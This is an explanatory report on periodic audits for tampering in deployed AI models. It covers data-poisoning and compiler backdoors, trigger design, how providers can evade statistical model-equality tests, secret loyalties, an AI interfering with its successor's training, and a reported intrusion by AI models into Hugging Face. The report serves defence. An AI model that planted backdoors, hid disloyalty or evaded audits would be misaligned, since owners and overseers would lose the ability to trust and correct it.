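# Detecting backdoors and tampering in deployed AI models with periodic audits

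## Models, backdoors and audits: the basic terms

A periodic audit of an AI model is a check that the owner repeats at intervals to find out whether someone has secretly altered the model. Owners need these checks because an attacker can change a model's training data or stored files without affecting its usual answers to customers or its scores on standard tests. The altered behaviour appears only in circumstances the attacker chose. The study of these audits draws on research into attacks on machine learning and on a branch of game theory in which one side spends resources on inspection while the other hides.

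### Making and serving a model

A language model learns how to answer from examples, rather than following rules written by engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a model as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. During training, the model processes a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Those strengths are the model's *weights*, and the examples are its *training data*. A large model has billions of weights, stored as numbers in a very large file, and nobody can work out the model's behaviour by reading that file the way a programmer reads source code. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider this the main difference from ordinary software security: a security tool can flag a malicious line of code, but the effect of harmful training examples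 is spread through the weights, with no such line to flag.

Training runs in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples to fit it for a particular task. During training, they save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*. For example, a team at the French research institute Inria released the Gaperon models in 2025 in three sizes, the largest with 24 billion weights. The team trained them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) over 15 months and saved hundreds of checkpoints.

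The developer of a finished model either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them and answers requests over the internet. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the product, which is the most important point for auditing in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards institute NIST. A firm that runs a model may therefore have started from weights trained by people it doesn't know, on text that nobody has read in full.

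The *serving software* sits between the weights and the user. It loads the weights onto the chips, puts the firm's standing instructions in front of the user's text, runs the model and passes on the result. After launch, the owner keeps changing the system by fine-tuning the model again, moving to a newer checkpoint, rewriting the instructions and patching the software. An audit has to distinguish these legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

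### A harmless backdoor

The Gaperon models contain a backdoor that their developers inserted deliberately. When given an English text, the models continue it in English. If a certain sequence of three Latin words is added, they continue in French, and a different Latin sequence makes them continue in German. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,000 web documents from outside the training data. The smallest model switched language about 90% of the time and the largest about 99%, although the passages that taught the switch were a tiny share of the training text and each appeared only once.

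The Latin words are the *trigger*, the input or circumstance that activates the hidden behaviour. The *backdoor* is the behaviour itself, planted in the model so that it appears only under a condition the attacker chose. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) puts this in symbols. Write f(x) for the model's response to an input x, and g(x, t) for the same input with the trigger t worked into it. A backdoored model then does two things:

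- its response f(x) to a clean input is a normal one;
- its response f(g(x, t)) to the triggered input is whatever the attacker specified.

The attacker wants the second property but needs the first to keep the backdoor hidden. An owner who tests her model on ordinary questions learns only about f(x), no matter how many she tries.

Besides words, a trigger can be a style of writing or a grammatical pattern (*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*), a pattern of meaning (*On the Privacy of LLMs*, 2026) or, for models that classify images, a small square of white pixels (Vassilev and colleagues). Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan". The NIST glossary's entry for "trojan" adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise users would stumble on it and become suspicious.

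*Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in a model's training data. Poisoning is done to the data, and it does not always produce a backdoor in the model. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested another family of models, Apertus, whose training text included a few conversations meant to teach the models to answer a trigger in German. The trigger did not work reliably in early tests, and the researchers suspect that there were too few examples.

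Language switching is convenient for backdoor experiments because it is harmless and a program can score it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) also uses an English-to-German switch, partly because researchers can measure it during pre-training. But the results may not carry over to dangerous backdoors. A language switch redirects an ability the model already uses openly, whereas a dangerous backdoor might bring out abilities that safety training normally suppresses.

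*Tampering* is any unauthorised change to a model's data, weights or serving software. The backdoor that the Gaperon team planted in its own model and announced was therefore not tampering. Tampering also doesn't have to involve a backdoor, since an attacker may instead make a model slower or less capable. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage, and expect routine performance monitoring to catch it fairly easily. A *stealthy compromise* is a takeover that such monitoring misses and that the owner does not notice until she checks. The attacker may have come in through public web text, a supplier's model or an employee's account, and the owner sees no sign of it in any of these cases.

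### Audits and their errors

An *audit* is a check of a model for tampering. It can be simple, such as computing a digital fingerprint (a "hash") of the weights in service and comparing it with the one on record, or laborious, such as searching the model's internal workings for signs of a hidden function. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the fingerprint comparison periodically and testing the model's behaviour and internals at every checkpoint. They concede that a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights takes a lot of computing.

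Audits can make two kinds of error, so measuring their accuracy takes two numbers. The *sensitivity*, written q, is the probability that an audit of a compromised model reports the compromise. The *false positive rate* is the probability that an audit of a clean model reports a compromise. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 5%, and that the model is compromised in 10 of 1,000 audits. On average, the test reports 9 of the 10 compromises and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six or seven is real. If the owner starts ignoring alarms because most are false, she will miss some compromises that the test reports, and the sensitivity in practice will be lower than the test's.

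A test's sensitivity, q, depends on the kind of tampering, and any figure for q applies only to a particular kind. A fingerprint comparison detects almost any change made to the weights after the owner recorded the fingerprint, so q is close to 1 for such changes. If a backdoor was already in the weights at that point, the two fingerprints match and q is 0.

*Restoration* means returning a compromised model to a state free of the attacker's change. The easy way is to reload a checkpoint from before the attack, which works if the owner has such a checkpoint and knows which one it is. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, every later checkpoint may carry the backdoor, and the owner may have to start again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

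Antoun and colleagues tried something close to removing a backdoor while keeping the rest of the model, using the Gaperon model with 8 billion weights. They broke its internal activity down into separate signals, looked for those that appear when the trigger does, and switched them off. With their tools trained on the ordinary text mixture, the best signals detected the French and German triggers equally well, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Switching off the candidate signals reduced the French response by up to 38 percentage points, but the same type of tool, applied at the same layer, reduced the German response by at most 2 points. Recognising a trigger is therefore a separate problem from disabling the response to it. Antoun and colleagues also knew the trigger in advance, which an auditor normally does not.

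### A compromise between two audits

Suppose an owner audits every 30 days, and an attacker changes the weights on day 12.

```
day 0          day 12               day 30               day 60
  |--------------X====================|--------------------|
audit:        attacker              audit:               audit:
clean         takes over            compromise found,    clean
                                    model restored

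  X====|  exposure time: 18 days
```

The time between audits is the *audit interval*, here 30 days. The time from the compromise to its discovery is the *exposure time*, here 18 days, because the model was compromised on day 12 and the audit on day 30 found the change. In normal use, the owner sees no difference between the model on day 11 and the model on day 29. The clean result from day 0 was correct, but it is no evidence about the model on day 13. If the audit on day 30 misses the change, the model stays compromised for another full interval, and the exposure time grows to at least 48 days.

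Banerjee and Aarne open their study with an imagined case in which foreign agents poison the training data of a popular coding assistant. The assistant then writes subtle flaws into American software, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary bugs. The developer finds out nine months later. By then the assistant has written nearly all new code, nobody can separate the sound code from the flawed code, and everything updated in those nine months is suspect. The longer such tampering goes undetected, the more the owner has to clean up.

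The owner of a model that appears to work normally has to decide how often to check it, how predictable the checks should be and which tests to use. More frequent audits shorten the time a compromised model can go undetected, but they cost more. Audits on fixed dates are easy to organise, but an attacker who knows the schedule can attack the day after one. A test inexpensive enough to run every hour may miss the backdoor that the owner should worry about most.

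### An example firm

To put numbers on these choices, we use a hypothetical firm that runs a single model. A full audit with restoration costs $100,000, and each day an attacker controls the model costs the firm $50,000. We assume at first that the audit always finds a compromise and that restoration always works.

The dollar figures matter less than their ratio. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, a game-theoretic study of hidden takeovers, score each player by the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving, which puts control and cost on one scale. On that scale the *move cost* of each side is a number of days:

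| | Cost of one action | Value of one day of control | Move cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (defender) | $100,000 | $50,000 | k0 = 2 days |
| Attacker | 10 times his value of a day | whatever a day is worth to him | k1 = 10 days |

The attacker's row has no dollar amounts because they affect the decision to attack only through k1, the attack's cost divided by its value per day. A petty fraudster might gain $2,000 a day and spend $20,000 on the attack, while an intelligence service might value a day at $1 million and spend $10 million. Both have k1 = 10, so they face the same decision.

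Auditing every two days would cost the firm $50,000 a day, the same as leaving the attacker in permanent control, so auditing more often than that would be worse than not auditing at all. The attacker loses on any attack that lasts less than 10 days. With audits every 30 days, the firm spends about $3,300 a day, or some $1.2 million a year. The attack in the timeline costs it another $900,000 and leaves the attacker with a net gain equal to the value of 8 days of control.

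If the attacker had known the audit dates and struck just after day 0, he would have held the model for almost 30 days. Subtracting 10 days for the attack itself leaves a net gain of about 20. An attacker who strikes at a random moment between audits holds the model for 15 days on average, for a net gain of 5. Knowing the audit dates is therefore worth about 15 days of control to him, which is more than the 10 days subtracted for the attack.

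The example understates the harm because it counts a flat $50,000 for each day of exposure and nothing after restoration. In the coding-assistant story, the damage continued long after the developer found the backdoor. When other people build on a model's output, a day of exposure may cost much more than the firm loses that day, which would make k0 smaller and frequent audits more attractive.

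## How a model can be compromised without notice

In the example, someone changed the weights of the firm's model on day 12. People call a model "compromised" in two other situations as well, and a check that works in one of them may be useless in another. The word can mean that:

- the stored weights differ from the ones the owner approved, because someone edited or replaced the file (*altered weights*);
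- the weights are the ones she approved, but they contain behaviour that someone planted before she approved them (*planted behaviour*);
- the weights are sound, but someone has changed the software around them (*altered software*), such as the standing instructions or the program that loads the model onto the chips.

An attacker can combine these methods. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious set of standing instructions could contain the trigger for a backdoor. Since those instructions accompany every request, the backdoor would then be active for all users.

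### Hard cases

Many firms rent a model over the internet and never see its weights. If the provider replaces the model without telling them, their last audit was of a model they no longer use. This isn't tampering, because the provider authorised the change. But the firms can't tell it from an attack on the provider, since from outside both look like a sudden change in the answers.

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world becomes less like the training data. For example, a fraud detector gets worse when fraudsters change their habits. Nobody has changed the weights or the software, so drift is not a compromise. It is harder to say whether a model has been compromised if its owner keeps training it on conversations with users, because the weights then change regularly with the owner's approval, and some of the users may be attackers.

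In a prompt injection, the model reads a web page or an email during a task, finds instructions in it and follows them. The attack affects only that task and does not change the model's weights or software, so an audit the next day would find nothing. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have made Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5-Max recite obscene lyrics by having it search for text he had posted online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, classed this as prompt injection, but said it could become data poisoning if the model had been trained on the same text.

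A model can be compromised even when its checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents, matches the one on record. This happens when an attacker poisons the training data, because the backdoor is already in the file when the checksum is first recorded. The file is exactly what the training run produced, but someone without authority shaped the model's behaviour.

### Points of entry

An attacker can get in at five points between the collection of the data and the running of the finished model.

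| Point of entry | Access needed | Trace left | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-training data | None inside the company | A few documents in a vast body of text | After the next training run |
| Post-training data | Usually an insider or a data supplier | Examples in a smaller, private dataset | After the next fine-tuning run |
| User feedback | Ordinary user accounts | Ratings and conversations in the provider's logs | Gradually |
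| Replacement of a checkpoint | Permission to write to the store of weights | A file that no longer matches its checksum | When the software next loads the weights |
| Compiler or serving software | Control of a tool or server that the owner trusts | A change in the software, with none in the data or weights | At the next build or restart |

The time an attack takes to reach the deployed model affects when to audit. An attacker can replace a file the day after an audit, but one who poisons public text has to wait for the developer to collect it, train on it and release the result. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) cites an estimate of about six months for this delay.

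### Public pre-training data

Anyone can put text on the public web, so an attacker can try to poison a model's training data without a break-in. He has little control over whether the developer trains on his documents, however, because the developer may never collect them or may filter them out. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach a "spray and pray" operation.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Large models train on so much text that writing even a small share of it is unrealistic, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested the assumption. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion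 weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text, and ran everything three times, for a total of 72 models.

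The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The team measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

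The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the team trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The largest model in the study is small by commercial standards, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and it says it did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a language-switching backdoor. The study is good evidence that a developer can't rely on the volume of training data to dilute poisoned documents, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a commercial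 assistant.

The amount of text required is unlikely to stop an attacker. The study cites an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one common training set. That is more than a thousand times the share that worked on the largest model. Filters make the attack harder but may not prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker would then have to place a thousand times as much, the equivalent of 250,000 documents, but this would still be only 0.00029% of the training text for a model with 5 trillion weights. Their calculation assumes that the number of poisoned documents needed stays the same for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiments, which nobody has shown.

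An attempt costs the attacker little but may fail. If one attempt in five works, a takeover costs him on average five times as much as an attempt, so k1 has to include the cost of the failed attempts.

### Post-training data and user feedback

In post-training, developers turn a pre-trained model into an assistant using smaller sets of chosen examples. Because most of these data are private, Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need an insider, although *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* points out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. An insider can also see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies, being more aware of the danger from outside, vet these data less carefully than web text.

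Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that inspecting training data can fail completely. They fine-tuned several models on data that gave them a liking for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, even though filters had removed the examples that referred to it. They then tried 11 defences on the data, including having a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked pick out suspicious examples, and having a language model rewrite every answer. No defence stopped the attack consistently. Models trained on clean data showed almost no such preference. The strength of the effect varied a lot. In one set of tests with Reagan as the subject, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on one model and 6% on another. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed the attack, but did worse on versions that the researchers had designed to need a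 trigger.

This kind of poisoning needs far more material. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Most of their datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples. The two studies planted different behaviours and can only be compared loosely, but together they suggest a trade-off for the attacker. A few hundred documents may be enough if their content is conspicuous, while poison that a careful reader can't recognise may require control over much of the dataset, which in practice means bribing an insider or being the supplier.

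Unlike the other methods, tampering through user feedback doesn't require inside access. Some developers train their models further on users' conversations and ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a group of users could gradually shift a model's behaviour by rewarding bad answers. They cite no experiment that measures how much feedback this would take. Stuart Millar of the security company Rapid7 told The Stack that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early example of poisoning by users, who got it to produce racist messages in 2016. Tay's behaviour was obvious, so the case provides little evidence about whether users could plant something hidden.

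An attacker who tampers with a model through user ratings needs time and accounts, and is likely to need more of both as the number of honest users grows. His ratings also remain in the provider's logs, where a cluster of accounts that reward the same odd answers might stand out. However, Banerjee and Aarne observe that weights in training have no stable fingerprint for the owner to compare against, and the same is true of a model that keeps learning from its users.

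### Replacing a checkpoint

An attacker with write access to the owner's stored weights can avoid most of this uncertainty. He can train a backdoored version elsewhere, test it until it works, and replace the approved file with it, bypassing any data filters.

The replacement leaves a clear trace, because the new file has a different checksum. Cruder changes, such as setting some weights to zero or adding random noise, also show up when the owner compares the model's performance with that of her saved checkpoints. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main danger, though they still worry about whole-model swaps. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) takes a different view of the present. Its author suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model, and thinks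 that, if so, a swap would probably be the easiest way to install a secretly disloyal one. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the piece a rough note, and the suspicion is not based on a survey of companies.

Both views can be right, since the trace helps only an owner who looks for it. A single break-in gives the attacker a short period of control if the owner compares checksums often, but if she never does, he controls the model for as long as she uses that version.

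### Compilers and serving software

Before a model runs on a particular chip, a program called a compiler often translates it into instructions for that chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls the compiler can add a backdoor during this translation. In their demonstration, the backdoor worked on every input containing the trigger and had no effect on other inputs. Inspecting the training data or the original weights would not have revealed the backdoor, because it was added later. The researchers conclude that an owner needs a record of where every component came from, including the compiler and the hardware specification.

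An attacker who does not control a widely used compiler can still offer an already compiled model for download or contribute code to a compiler project. Clifford and colleagues mention a precedent in related software, in which someone slipped a malicious component into PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models that people had downloaded more than 15 million times in a month.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker designs a model to respond normally before compilation, even to the trigger. After compilation, the trigger activates the backdoor. This case fits partly under two of the meanings of "compromised", because the attacker prepares the weights but the backdoor exists only in the compiled version. An auditor who tested the original weights would see normal behavior even with the exact trigger, so she has to test the version that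 customers use.

Changing the standing instructions is simpler than any of this. An attacker needs access to the server or to the account of someone who edits the instructions, but no knowledge of machine learning. The change is also easy to find, since the instructions are ordinary text that the owner can compare with her approved copy.

### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of leading AI systems, because states have the budget, the skills and a record of sabotaging military and industrial systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, including executives, who can often override security rules. They think terrorist groups are also moderately likely to try, but would mostly be limited to crude poisoning of public data. The last attacker they consider is an AI system with its own goals that interferes with the training of its successor,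 though they judged that models at the time of writing lacked the ability to do this.

They leave out ordinary criminals because ransomware and data theft pay better. A criminal's move cost, k1, is high because a day of control is worth little to him.

The attacker's aim also affects how easy tampering is to detect. If a model favours one government on every political question, asking it enough of them will reveal the bias, whereas a backdoor doesn't affect the model's behaviour until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", in which a model works for the attacker all the time and decides for itself when to hide it. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, so it can be planted behaviour without being a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this, and Forethought's note suggests that behavioural tests alone could probably still detect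 a secret loyalty.

### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

Developers score and compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. These questions are ordinary inputs, so a backdoored model answers them normally. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. They also behaved normally when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, so a tester who tries a similar phrase gets no hint that it is close to the real one.

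She is unlikely to hit the trigger by luck. If a test question has a probability p of containing it, the probability that at least one of n questions does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is roughly n × p when p is very small. Clifford and colleagues put the difficulty of guessing their text trigger at 22 bits, which means about 4.2 million equally likely possibilities for someone who already knows what style of trigger to look for. If each question were a random guess among these, a benchmark of 10,000 questions would have a 0.24% chance of including the right one. Ordinary text does worse than random guessing here, since the researchers found no instance of the trigger in the whole of Wikipedia. An auditor who knew the style could, with patience, try all 4.2 million. Their image trigger has 300 bits, and no search could get through that many possibilities.

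Even if a test question happened to trigger the backdoor, the wrong answer would probably go unnoticed. One wrong answer in 10,000 lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point, and models give wrong answers for many reasons.

Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't help if the trigger is something that never occurs in the laboratory, such as a particular customer's name in the code the model is editing. The owner also learns hardly more about a backdoor from twelve monthly runs of the same benchmark than from one, because a trigger missing from the first run is missing from all of them.

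### Recorded cases

In all the poisoning and compiler experiments above, researchers attacked models under their own control. Real incidents are rarer and harder to interpret.

The best-known claim of poisoning in a released language model concerns R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny the Liberator had published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) for more than 25 models in a public code repository. In early 2025, R1 dropped its safety rules in response to a prompt that mentioned him, while it had no internet access. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository, and called this a real case of data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as proof that such attacks are already happening.

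Figueroa and Pliny infer what was in the training data from the model's answers, without showing any of the data. They also report no comparison with a similar model that was not trained on the repository, or with a similar prompt that left out Pliny's name. Without such a comparison, R1 may simply have been easy to jailbreak. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that three general techniques also got past the safety rules of DeepSeek's models at significant rates. The repository was public and may well have been in R1's training data, but nobody has shown that this caused the behaviour.

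In July 2026, intruders got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts models that others download. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and identifies the attackers as AI models run by OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that although no altered package went out, the intruders may have had the access to alter one.

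There are confirmed cases of a different kind of tampering, in which a model file carries malicious code. Some file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs on the user's computer when she loads or uses the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, and classed two of these as real-world malware. Users had downloaded one of the two 108 times in the three days before the scan caught it. By 19 August, the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of which they also classed as real-world malware.

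The true numbers are probably higher. To see what their scanner missed, Ali and Case ran other tools on 10,000 of the models and checked every alarm by hand. They found eight malicious models, five of which their scanner had caught.

The scanner monitors what a model file does to the computer, such as opening a connection to an unknown server. A model that writes flawed code when triggered does nothing unusual to the computer it runs on, so it would pass. These scans therefore don't measure how many public models contain planted behaviour.

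## Checking that the weights and the served model are unchanged

The owner of a model can easily find out whether someone has replaced its files by comparing them with a record she made when she approved them. Customers who rent the model over the internet never see the files, so they have to use statistics to judge from the answers whether the provider still runs the same model.

### Hashes and signatures

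A cryptographic hash function computes a fingerprint, or hash, of a file. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷.

An attacker who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the recorded hash. A digital signature guards against this. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for the hash. Anyone can use the corresponding public key to check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key can sign a different hash.

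Large models consist of many files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign them all at once:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration files and, if the signer wishes, the datasets.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
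3. It signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model itself untouched.
4. Whoever receives the model checks the signature on the manifest.
5. She then recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the manifest.

The documentation for the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, puts the last two steps in the same order. Without step 4, an attacker could supply their own manifest, and without step 5, they could change the files and leave the signed manifest in place. The signature must also come from the expected signer, so the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* includes that signer's identity. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is already adopting it.

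Private keys are the weak point. Google (2023) warned that software producers often leak their secrets because signing is hard to set up properly. It recommends Sigstore, a set of tools that lets a developer sign through an existing account instead of guarding a key for years. Sigstore records each signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. An attacker who takes over the account can still sign a model, but the signature will appear in the log, so *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises signers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. According to Google (2025), the log also prevents anyone from passing off different models to different users as the same release.

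### What a matching hash proves

A match proves that the files are the ones the signer signed. If someone replaces or edits them later, the check is practically certain to detect it (sensitivity q is practically 1), provided the keys and the reference hashes are safe.

The check is also cheap. A model with 24 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 48 gigabytes, which a machine that hashes one gigabyte a second can process in under a minute. If each check costs the example firm $5, hourly checks cost $120 a day, compared with about $3,300 a day for a full audit every 30 days. A replaced file would stay in service for an hour at most, so an attacker with a move cost of 10 days would lose nearly everything he spent.

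An attacker would do better to use a method that the check doesn't cover, such as poisoning the training data before the owner signs the model. If he steals the signing key or bribes someone entitled to use it, he can sign his own version. If he controls the machine that does the checking, he can make it report a match. The owner can make this harder by running the check on a separate machine and keeping the reference hashes there.

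A hash can also change when the model's behaviour has not. If an engineer converts the weights to another file format, the hash changes even though the model's answers may not. The mismatch shows that the file has changed, but someone still has to find out why.

### From the data to the running machine

A *provenance record* documents how a model was made, which a signature on the finished model does not show. For each training run, the training system records the hashes of the dataset, the training code, the starting checkpoint and the resulting checkpoint, then signs the whole entry. The next run starts from that resulting checkpoint and adds its own entry, so the entries form a chain from the data to the released model.

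The chain helps most after someone finds poisoned data in a particular dataset, because the owner can look up which checkpoints were trained on it and restore the last one saved before it was used. The chain does not show whether a dataset is harmless.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend such records, together with tamper-proof logs, but the tools are incomplete. Maruseac and colleagues say the signing standard is meant to include details such as training-data sources later. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that the common formats for documenting a model's history lack cryptographic verification, and reports that no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. His draft, which is one person's proposal and not a standard, describes a chain that would do this.

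A correct file on disk doesn't guarantee that the server is running it. *Hardware attestation* extends the check to the running machine. Some processors have a protected zone that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software and weights loaded into this zone and signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The user compares the signed hashes with published ones before sending any requests.

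Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much the protection slows a server running a model of 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. The wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, the server produced 15% fewer tokens a second. The slowdown might be different for a large model spread over many chips.

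With attestation, the user trusts the chip maker instead of the provider. The user also needs to know which hashes to expect for both the weights and the software, and Cai and colleagues argue that this requires open-source serving software. If a compiler inserted a backdoor before the measurement, the compromised model would still pass unless someone had independently established what the compiled model should look like.

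### Testing a model through its answers

Most customers get neither files nor attestations. They can still ask the model the same questions at two different times and compare the answers, but a language model's output is partly random, so an unchanged model also gives different answers. The customer therefore has to compare two *distributions* of answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The customer collects a reference sample, either from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date, and a second sample from the service today. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is a distance between the samples:

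D = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two current answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a current one).

If both samples come from the same model, the averages are about equal and D is close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model and computed D for each. They reported a change when the observed D was larger than 95% of those values, which sets the false positive rate at 5%. Statisticians call the sensitivity of such a test its *power*.

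With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against models that had been quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save money) or watermarked. In the summer of 2024, the researchers then audited 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

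In one experiment relevant to backdoors, they fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on continuing passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the code. Installing a backdoor by fine-tuning may also slightly change the model's ordinary answers, which a customer could notice without knowing the trigger. But the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and an attacker could try to keep the change small.

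A false positive rate of 5% also means that a customer who tests an unchanged model every week can expect 2.6 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. She can set a stricter threshold, which lowers the test's power, or repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

### How a provider can evade the test

If a provider sends only a share s of requests to a different model and answers the rest with the original model, the expected distance shrinks to s² times its full value, so at 20% only 4% of it remains. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a mildly quantised model at a 20% share, the test of Gao and colleagues raised an alarm about as often as it would for an unchanged model. On smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantised version.

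A provider, or an outside attacker who has tampered with its servers, could also recognise the audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. The customer's best defence is to make her test questions look like her normal traffic, which rules out well-known benchmarks.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. At one reseller, the answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test would not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

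### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Later work has tried to make tests cheap enough to run all the time. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) told several models apart by comparing simple linguistic features of the generated text. Other researchers reduced the cost by asking for a single token.

Before picking a token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record these numbers for the first token of the answer. The numbers vary between identical requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside others, so they average each token's values over several requests and test whether the averages have changed.

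The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models, some barely changed. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that comparing the original with a changed model gives a higher score than comparing two samples from the original. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The method reached 0.915, while Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.670. The method could detect a change as small as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, which an attacker could also use. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

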